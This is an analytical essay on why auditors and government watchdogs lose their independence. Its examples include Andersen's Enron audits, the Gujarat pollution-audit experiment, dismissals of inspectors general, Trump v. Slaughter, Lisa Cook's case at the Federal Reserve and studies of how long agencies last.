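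From the 1950s the firm also sold advice on computers, and consulting eventually outgrew auditing. The main consulting business broke away in 2000, but by then the accountants had built another. Enron, a Houston energy company, was one of their best customers, and in 2000 it paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, criticises Enron's directors for also letting Andersen do internal audit work, because an outside auditor should not have to judge its own work.

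Enron kept losses and debts out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some of which its chief financial officer ran. Andersen earned $5.7 million from work connected with the partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Four related entities, called the Raptors, were supposed to compensate Enron if its investments lost value. But they depended largely on Enron's own shares for the money, so they were likely to fail when Enron needed them.

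Carl Bass, one of the Andersen experts who advised its auditors on difficult questions, began objecting to Enron's accounting in 1999, as the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* reports. He later questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a deal with Blockbuster, the video rental chain. When two of the Raptors could not cover their losses, Enron proposed using the other two to make up the difference. Bass and a colleague advised that this broke the accounting rules. Andersen's Enron audit team, led by David Duncan, disregarded their advice, according to trial testimony in Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*.

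Enron then complained about Bass. "Client sees need to replace Carl," an Andersen executive wrote in a note quoted in Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*. In 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. At Andersen, the partner who looked after the client could overrule the firm's experts, and the client could get one of them moved. The US Navy's submarine programme managers, by contrast, cannot overrule its technical office.

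Enron's directors had also received warnings. In May 1999 and May 2000, Andersen showed the directors' audit committee lists of high-priority risks in Enron's financial reporting, but it still approved the accounts. The lists are among the exhibits from a hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

In October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and reduced its stated net worth by $1.2 billion. It went bankrupt on 2 December. A committee of its directors investigated, and their *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) criticised Andersen's audits. Andersen called the investigation a "self-review" meant to protect the directors. This objection had some merit, since Winokur had chaired Enron's finance committee, but Andersen had also reviewed transactions on which it had been paid to advise.

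Andersen's staff had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. The Justice Department charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, clients left, and a jury convicted the firm in June. By the end of August, Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then almost all of the firm's 85,000 employees had left.

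### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep the client for ten years. If a critical report makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. If a false report has a 2% chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $150 million to outweigh the lost business, since 2% of $150 million is $3 million. If the chance of exposure rises to 20%, the threshold falls to $15 million. If the client cannot dismiss the auditor, honesty costs nothing, and even a small penalty should be enough to deter a false report. Selling consulting to the same client raises the annual profit, which increases the temptation to report falsely.

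Letting a company choose its auditor can bias reports even if every auditor is honest. Accounts depend on judgements, such as how many customers will pay what they owe. Suppose one auditor in five would sincerely accept a doubtful figure. A company that consults five auditors has a 67% chance of finding at least one who would accept it. The same bias can arise whenever people choose who checks their work, including when a frontier AI developer hires a firm to test its models.

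Economists have long argued that investors value an audit only if they trust the auditor, so an auditor that lies for one client risks losing all of them. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo concluded that big audit firms should be harder to corrupt than small ones because they have more clients to lose. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion in 2001, so by this reasoning Andersen should have dropped Enron rather than risk its reputation.

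But the people making the decision did not face the same risks as the firm. Duncan's career depended on Enron, whereas a scandal would hurt tens of thousands of his colleagues. In February 2001, when Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Scandals also take years to emerge, and Andersen had survived others. In June 2001 it agreed to pay a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, and kept most of its clients.

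Andersen may not have been unusually bad, either. The legal scholars Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey found that its large clients had not corrected their published accounts significantly more often than other big audit firms' large clients had. If they are right, hiring a rival would not have solved the problem.

Reputation also does little when customers have few alternatives. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the main credit rating agencies, which bond sellers pay, gave their top rating to many mortgage investments that later failed. The same agencies still dominate the market. Andersen's collapse left only four big audit firms, and when one, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors settled instead of going to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing the four firms to three.

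### An auditor for the auditors

Until 2002, government agencies and the accountants' own associations shared the work of regulating auditors. Enron's bankruptcy raised doubts about whether this arrangement was adequate (Congressional Research Service, 2002). In June 2002 another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted overstating its profits by $3.8 billion, and in July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

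The law forbids auditors to sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. A committee of directors who are not managers must now choose the auditor, and the partner in charge of the audit must be replaced every five years. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them. The board gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies and stockbrokers, so the audit firms cannot cut off its funds.

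The board's inspectors examine 50 to 60 audits a year at each of the four biggest firms, mostly risky ones, according to the National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. They record a serious deficiency when the auditors did not have enough evidence for their opinion, though the accounts may still be correct. Across all firms, they found such deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four biggest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the improvement continued in 2025.

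These figures probably exaggerate how common poor audits are, because inspectors pick difficult cases. The trend is also hard to interpret, because the rate will fall if inspectors become more lenient or firms learn which files to prepare more carefully. KPMG went further and hired former employees of the board, who brought it secret lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

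Better evidence comes from foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. Some of their governments let the board inspect local auditors, and others refused. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries may differ in other ways, but his finding suggests that auditors become stricter when someone may check their work.

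Auditors probably still miss plenty of fraud. When Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard at the old accounts. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the frauds exposed at these companies to estimate that only about a third of frauds at large American companies normally come to light. Their data come mostly from the years around 2002, so the share may have changed.

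### The audit board since 2025

The board is fairly independent of the audit firms but not of the SEC, which appoints the board's members and approves its standards and budget, as Ho explains in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates*. Sarbanes-Oxley let the SEC remove members only for cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that limit in 2010. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, under a Democratic president.

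In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the plan. That July the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. In January 2026 the SEC replaced her with Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the four big firms, and appointed three other new members (Ho 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*).

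The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000. The cuts include $6 million from inspections and $4 million from enforcement, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*. Atkins defended the cuts in a statement (SEC, 2026), arguing that the board's fee works like a tax on public companies and that the board must not burden businesses excessively. Logothetis plans to overhaul inspections, according to Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026). He has also asked which parts of a new rule on how firms manage audit quality are unnecessary (Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026).

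A retired audit partner knows where auditors cut corners, so his appointment does not prove regulatory capture. We can't infer his plans from the good inspection results for 2025, because the inspections took place before he arrived. If deficiency rates keep falling while companies correct their accounts as often as before, weaker inspections will be a more likely explanation than better audits.

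### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from managers to directors, but the company still pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues went further in an experiment with the pollution board of the Indian state of Gujarat, in which the audited factories neither chose nor paid their auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

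Since 1996 a court order had required Gujarat's more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the board. The rules already barred auditors from checking the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify any who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile mill cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

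The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors getting 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter getting 35,000.

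Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

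The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of the total. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories that could not dismiss them, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This makes sense, because the pollution board rarely closed a factory or cut off its power for being slightly over a limit, but usually did so, or threatened to, when a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold. The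 size of the effect is uncertain because it comes partly from a few very high readings at factories under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part worked, and did it last?

Each factory got either the whole package or none of it, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and rechecking. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began in the second year, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered. But the bonus began for everyone in the new system at the same time, so something else may have caused the jump. Auditors at factories under the old system also became more accurate after engineers had rechecked one of their clients, which suggests that rechecking matters by itself.

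Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without rechecking, auditors could keep the higher fee and still make up the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. And an auditor assigned at random but paid too little could not afford to take the measurements. The example of the $3 million client also supports combining the measures, since random assignment reduces what an auditor loses by being honest and rechecking increases what it risks by lying.

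Gujarat kept only part of the package. The pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012, but had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Software now assigns the auditors, but by 2019 nobody was repeating measurements at the factories, and officials only read the reports. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but did not adopt it.

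India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined reports on 26 large industrial sites from 2017 to 2019. Its *Other important issues* (2022) describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and other official data, criticizes the lack of public access to the reports, and concludes that the scheme's purpose was "defeated". The mismatches do not prove that auditors lied, and the sites included power stations and refineries, whereas the experiment covered mostly textile mills. But without rechecking, the board had no good way to tell whether a mismatch came from a false reading or an honest difference.

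India introduced national rules for environmental auditors in 2025. The rules provide for random assignment (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*), but companies may also hire auditors themselves to check their own compliance (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). The rules leave payment to later guidelines. If those guidelines let factories negotiate the fee, a factory could still offer a randomly assigned auditor more money for a more favorable report.

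## What protects government watchdogs from the government?

The factories in the Gujarat experiment could not choose or dismiss their auditors, because a state board and a court had authority over both. A national government has no such authority above it. Its watchdogs report its mistakes but depend on it for their jobs and funding, so their protection has to come from another branch of government or from public opinion. The United States has tried several kinds of protection, and President Donald Trump has tested most of them since 2025.

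### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside a federal agency, audits its spending, and investigates fraud and misconduct. Congress created the system in 1978. Cornett (2025) counts 74 inspectors general in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*. The president nominates about half of them, including those for every cabinet department, and the Senate confirms them. Agency heads appoint the rest. Both the president and the agency heads are supposed to ignore party when they choose.

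Inspectors general cannot order an agency to change anything. They report to the head of the agency and, twice a year, to Congress. If they find an especially serious problem, they can tell the head immediately, and the head must send the report to Congress within seven days. The head therefore cannot legally keep bad news from the lawmakers who set the agency's budget. In the 2024 financial year, the inspectors general's offices cost $3.9 billion and reported $71 billion in savings and recovered money, including savings that agencies would make only if they followed the offices' advice.

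The president may dismiss an inspector general for any reason. Congress relied on delay and publicity instead of for-cause protection. Since 2008 the president has had to notify Congress 30 days before a dismissal. Trump removed five inspectors general and acting inspectors general in 2020, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. In 2022 Congress began to require detailed reasons for each dismissal.

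On 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". Counts range from 17 to 19, partly because the White House also tried to dismiss the Treasury's inspector general when that post was vacant. In the cabinet departments, only the inspectors general for Justice and Homeland Security kept their jobs. Trump called such dismissals standard. The closest precedent was in 1981, when Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general he had inherited, though he later rehired several. Presidents Obama and Biden each removed one.

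Some later dismissals came soon after an inspector general reported a problem, and one reportedly came just before. Pasternak (2026) describes several in *Undoing Accountability*, a highly critical report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. On 10 February 2025 the inspector general for USAID, the foreign aid agency, warned that cuts had weakened the checks on humanitarian aid, and Trump dismissed him the next day. In May the acting inspector general for the Department of Education told Congress that the department was withholding documents, and Trump removed her within two weeks. In November he dismissed the acting inspector general for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, who was reportedly about to send Congress a similar complaint. The timing alone does not prove a motive, but the offices' staff noticed it. Cornett reports that after the USAID dismissal, one employee told a Senate committee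 that the 1978 law "doesn't protect us at all".

Eight of the inspectors general dismissed in January sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, because he had not given Congress notice or reasons. But she refused to reinstate them, holding that they had not shown irreparable harm. Reinstatement might not have lasted anyway, because, as Cornett had pointed out before the ruling, the administration could give proper notice and dismiss them again. In October Trump dismissed the inspector general for the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice or a stated reason.

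Congress wrote the notice rule assuming that presidents would want to avoid a public argument with lawmakers. In 2025 the president's party controlled both houses and mostly did not want that argument either, so he faced few consequences for breaking the rule.

### Empty posts and smaller offices

By October 2025, more than three-quarters of the inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant. More than half were still vacant after the Senate had confirmed some replacements, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, published by CREW, a group that campaigns on government ethics. Career officials run these offices until the posts are filled, but they know the president can replace them at any time.

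Six of Trump's first eight appointees had held political or policy jobs in his administrations. Cheryl Mason, for example, advised the secretary of veterans affairs until July 2025 and became the department's inspector general in August. Other nominees have more conventional backgrounds. Heidi Semann came from an inspector general's office, and Mark Greenblatt, an inspector general Trump had dismissed, told Government Executive (2026) that she was a "marked improvement" on earlier choices.

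The offices also lost 16.6% of their staff between January 2025 and early 2026, a larger cut than in the government as a whole, according to The Daily Record's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026). Pasternak puts the loss since 2024 at about 12% and reports that the Treasury's office shrank from 224 people to 156. In September 2025 the White House budget office refused to release the next year's money for the council that trains inspectors general and runs their shared websites and hotlines, although the council had funds in its account. The council survived, and by March 2026 Mason was about to lead it.

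Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for Homeland Security, had kept his job through the January dismissals. In March 2026 he told Congress that the department had blocked his office's access to at least eight databases and was holding up a criminal investigation. A month earlier, the department's chief lawyer had suggested that the secretary could shut down the office's investigations. The secretary can legally block some work on sensitive subjects but must explain the decision to Congress. Cuffari's warning reached Congress, as lawmakers had intended in 1978, but he could not make Congress act on it.

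### Tenure for commissioners

Congress gave stronger protection to the commissioners who run many regulatory agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. A 1914 law gave them for-cause protection.

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who had publicly called it an instrument of oppression. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1926 that a president could dismiss a postmaster at will, but in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) it unanimously decided that this rule did not apply to FTC commissioners. The justices reasoned that the commission exercised no executive power, because it helped Congress by investigating and the courts by judging cases.

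That description was doubtful in 1935 and became harder to defend as the FTC gained powers. From 2010 the Court narrowed the precedent by striking down protections for members of the accounting oversight board and then for the heads of two financial agencies.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any fault. Lower courts sided with Slaughter because they had to follow the 1935 decision. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three.

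### Who should answer to whom?

In the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts concludes that the president must be able to dismiss at will any official who uses executive power. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who cannot carry out every law alone, so officials do it on the president's behalf. Roberts argues that these officials must answer to the president, because if they can defy the president, voters cannot tell whom to blame when the laws are carried out badly. He thinks the FTC clearly uses executive power because it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies.

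Roberts also argues that commissioners whom the president cannot control tend to depend more on Congress, so tenure does not free them from politics.

His argument is partly about how to correct mistakes. Popper preferred two-party systems to coalitions for a similar reason. But a presidential election is a crude way to correct a regulator. Voters cast one vote on everything a president has done in four years, and a president in a second term cannot run again. If the FTC wrongly drops a case against a company, hardly anyone will change their vote because of it.

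Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), they argued that the Constitution has no clause on the president's power to dismiss officials, that its drafters did not debate one, and that early American politicians disagreed about the power. Alexander Hamilton, whom Roberts quotes repeatedly, once wrote that the Senate would have to consent before a president could "displace" an official. Roberts replies that Hamilton may have meant replacing an official rather than removing one.

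The two sides also disagree about what Congress decided in 1789, when it set up the first departments and worded the laws to assume that the president could remove their heads. The dissenters say this settled only whether the president had such a power, not whether Congress could limit it. Roberts answers that if the power comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit the power to pardon.

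Finally, the dissenters point out that Congress has been creating independent commissions since 1887 and gave them wide powers on the understanding that no president would control them. Roberts replies that a long practice can still be unconstitutional. In 1983 the Court struck down a type of congressional veto that appeared in nearly 300 statutory provisions.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had foreseen the ruling. The Court removed the commissioners' protection but kept the agencies' powers, so presidents may now control powers that Congress would not have given them directly.

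Congress had protected the leaders of more than two dozen agencies in this way, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The dissenters listed the Securities and Exchange Commission and the nuclear regulator among the agencies now at risk; Trump had dismissed a member of the latter in 2025 (The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026)). The ruling could also affect ordinary civil servants, many of whom are also legally protected from arbitrary dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad" and noted that the majority made no exception for these employees.

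### An exception for the central bank

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets interest rates. Presidents are often tempted to push for low rates before an election, because any inflation comes later. Congress therefore gave the bank's seven governors 14-year terms and allowed the president to remove them only for cause. One term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years can expect to fill two seats, unless governors leave early.

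In August 2025 Trump told Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, that she was dismissed because she might have made false statements on mortgage documents. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency had referred the accusation to prosecutors, reportedly without following ethics rules that required him to send it to his agency's inspector general first. Cook called the accusation a pretext for removing her because she would not give in to political pressure over interest rates (Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*).

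On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that "cause" for removal must mean unfitness for the job, not the president's wish for someone more agreeable. The president also had to explain the evidence to Cook and give her a chance to respond by a set deadline. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

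Roberts justified the exception by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which no president fully controlled. He recalled the "ruinous financial panics" that followed when the country gave up such a bank (WHYY's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026)). Kavanaugh warned that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the world economy.

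Justice Clarence Thomas thought the exception contradicted *Slaughter*. The *Slaughter* dissenters, who supported Cook, also asked why only an agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule. The historical distinction is rather weak, because the Federal Reserve also writes and enforces rules for banks, a power the majority would call executive if the FTC held it. The likely damage to the economy explains the exception better.

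Cook's position is still not secure. The Court did not decide whether the accusation was true, and Trump promised "appropriate action immediately", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. He could give her a hearing and try again. Lawyers disagree about how much the Court settled. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the governors' protection, while The National Law Review says the constitutional question remains open.

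### How Congress closed its own technology adviser

In *Slaughter*, Roberts left Congress free to create independent bodies that help it with its own work, for example by investigating and supplying information. Congress once had such a body for technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but closed it without pressure from a president.

Congress relied too heavily on the executive branch for technical advice, so in 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the office's board and appointed its director to a six-year term. Committees asked for studies, and the board decided which to approve. For each study, the staff consulted a panel of experts and interested parties. The office usually set out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one. It published about 750 studies, on subjects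 from lie detectors to nuclear war.

Its best-known dispute concerned President Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, wrote in a paper for the office that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy. The Defense Department asked the office to withdraw it. Outside experts reviewed the paper, and the office stood by it.

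Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government. They wanted to start with Congress itself, and the OTA was an easy target. It cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself, and had about 140 permanent staff. Critics said its studies often arrived after the vote and that other bodies could do the work. Some Republicans also thought it favoured Democrats and still resented its missile defence paper. Several other Republicans defended it, and the House voted to keep a smaller version, but the Senate disagreed. The office closed at the end of September 1995.

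Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. Rush Holt, a physicist in the House, repeatedly urged it to do so. In 2018 the House rejected a proposal to spend $2.5 million on reopening the office. The next year a House committee approved $6 million, but the final budget left it out. By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had set up its own science and technology team. A study that Congress had commissioned recommended strengthening existing bodies instead of reviving the old one. Most members had also arrived after 1995, so they had never used the office and had little reason to want it back.

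### Which protections held?

| | Legal tenure | Budget | Who else it reports to | Public standing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | None, only notice and reasons | Congress votes it, and the White House can delay it | Congress | Low | Mass dismissals, smaller offices |
| FTC commissioners | For-cause protection until 2026 | Congress votes it | Congress | Modest | Dismissals upheld |
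| Federal Reserve governors | For-cause protection | The bank's own income | Congress | High | Cook still in office in June 2026 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Six-year term for its director | Congress votes it | Nobody outside Congress | Low | Closed |

Legal tenure protected only the officials for whom the Supreme Court was willing to enforce it. FTC commissioners had tenure by law for more than a century, but it stopped protecting them once at least five justices rejected the reasoning behind it. Until then it had been useful, because presidents generally left commissioners alone while they expected to lose in court.

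A separate budget does not protect a watchdog if the president can choose who runs it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress cannot cut off its funds in the annual budget. But since 2020 the president has been able to fire its director without cause. In February 2025 Trump put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge of the bureau. Vought declined its next payment from the Federal Reserve and told the staff to stop work.

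Reporting to a second authority ensures that someone outside the agency hears bad news, but it protects the watchdog only if that authority will defend it. The GAO has done better than the inspectors general because it works for Congress alone. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. House Democrats could therefore ask the GAO to study the vacancies among inspectors general without going through the president (NOTUS's *House Democrats Call for a Probe Into Inspector General Vacancies*). But Congress can act against its own watchdogs, as it did in 1995. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by almost half, though Congress eventually kept the budget level.

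Public standing seems to have made the most difference. The Federal Reserve had every protection in the table, so we cannot tell from its survival alone which one mattered. But FTC commissioners had very similar legal tenure, and the same Court upheld their dismissal on the same day. People with savings, mortgages and investments would quickly notice if a president took control of interest rates, while few would notice the loss of an inspector general or a technology report. Lawmakers creating a new watchdog, such as an AI regulator, can give it legal tenure but not a reputation in advance.

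### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Inspectors general will then report to committees whose leaders can demand documents and testimony and have more reason to act on criticism of the administration. Reuters' *The next Congress is already writing its oversight agenda* (2026) predicted in June that a change of control would probably bring aggressive investigations. However, the election did not restore anyone's job or legal protection.

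The new Senate could also reject nominees for inspector general whom it considers too partisan, but that would leave posts empty, and the president could keep choosing acting officials. Refusing to confirm commissioners could leave some agencies unable to act, because they need a minimum number of members. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require larger majorities for commissions' decisions, so that members from the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. But this would help only if the president appointed members from the other party, and he has left the FTC with none.

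Trump could veto any new protection, and Democrats would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Even then, another ordinary law could not restore the FTC commissioners' tenure. The Supreme Court would have to overturn its ruling, or the country would have to amend the Constitution.

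## What do statistics and experiments add to the case histories?

Congress closed its technology office in 1995, soon after a new majority took over, and President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in his first week back in office. A few such cases cannot show whether institutions usually end this way or decline gradually. Some scholars have proposed general theories of how institutions decay, and others have measured how long hundreds of agencies, constitutions and international bodies lasted.

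### Three theories of decay

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that American regulatory commissions have a life cycle. Public anger at an industry produces a new commission, sometimes after decades of campaigning. The young commission is eager but inexperienced, and companies fight it in court. Then the public loses interest, and the commission deals mostly with the industry and learns to get along with it. In old age it protects the companies it once fought, until a scandal brings reform. If Bernstein was right, regulators should get weaker as they age.

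The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulators are usually not vigorous even when new, because industries typically seek regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. A rule that costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and brings ten companies $10 million each will have ten determined supporters and hardly any opponents. On this theory, a regulator's age should make little difference to how it treats the industry, and the industry should oppose abolishing it.

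James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen (2010) described how institutions change when nobody abolishes them. Besides drift, they identified layering, in which people add new rules beside the old ones, and conversion, in which people turn existing rules to a new purpose. The Yongzheng emperor's secret letters, which bypassed the Censorate, were a kind of layering. Wei Zhongxian's allies converted the Censorate when they used it against the court's critics. The theory predicts that an institution's opponents will replace or convert it if nobody can veto the change. Otherwise they will have to settle for layering, or for drift, which requires only that nobody updates the rules. Drift and conversion are more likely where officials have a lot of freedom in applying the rules.

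### Counting deaths

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman published the best-known early count of US agencies in 1976, which *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) challenged. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) does the same kind of work on constitutions. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?* covers bodies that governments set up by agreement, and identifies outside shocks as a leading reason they end.

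| | Sample | What counted as death | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US agencies that existed in 1923 | The unit disappeared; a move or a new name did not count | 27 (15%) dead by 1973 |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | Abolition, or a change of name, location and functions together | 251 (59%) dead by the end of 1997 |
| Elkins and colleagues | National constitutions since 1789 | Formal replacement or suspension | Only half live more than 19 years |
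| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 international organisations founded from 1815 to 2005 | Dissolution, expiry, merger, replacement or ten years of inactivity | 218 (39%) dead by 2015 |

Lewis's article gives 62% instead of the correct 59%, which appears in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis also describes Kaufman's sample as 421 agencies, but that total includes agencies founded after 1923.

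Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, and about 3.8% of them closed in an average year, compared with about 0.3% of Kaufman's. Lewis points out that Kaufman compared only 1923 and 1973, and so missed every agency that opened and closed between those dates. That cannot explain the whole difference, because at 3.8% a year only about one in seven of the agencies that existed in 1923 would have lasted until 1973, whereas 85% did. Kaufman's agencies were probably less likely to close. They all belonged to executive departments, which may protect them, and many had already survived their early years.

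Kaufman and Lewis also disagreed about when an agency counts as dead. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has ceased to exist if its former staff carry on the same work under a new legal name. Kaufman tended to answer no, and anyone who does will find much more continuity. Under Lewis's rule, the Atomic Energy Commission died in 1974, even though its regulatory staff carried on at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

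### What kills an agency?

Lewis found that an agency is about 67% more likely to die in a given year if the president belongs to a different party from the president in office when it was founded. The risk also roughly doubles when one party controls both the White House and Congress. This fits Mahoney and Thelen's claim that vetoes prevent open abolition. Lewis's data cannot show whether agencies that survive because government is divided then drift instead.

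Poor performance seems to matter less than politics in whether an agency is closed. British executive agencies that missed their targets between 1989 and 2012 were no more likely to close than those that met them. Ministers were more likely to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that depended less on the annual budget were somewhat less likely to close.

Airline deregulation is a famous counterexample to Stigler's theory. The Civil Aeronautics Board had kept American air fares high and new airlines out of the market, and most of the established airlines opposed deregulation. Congress deregulated the industry anyway in 1978 and later closed the board.

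Legal protection seems to help agencies survive. Lewis found that agencies created by a law were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive order. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) found that agencies with some insulation from the president, such as fixed terms for their leaders, lasted longer than others. But his data come from decades when courts upheld for-cause protection for commissioners, and the Supreme Court removed most of that protection in June 2026.

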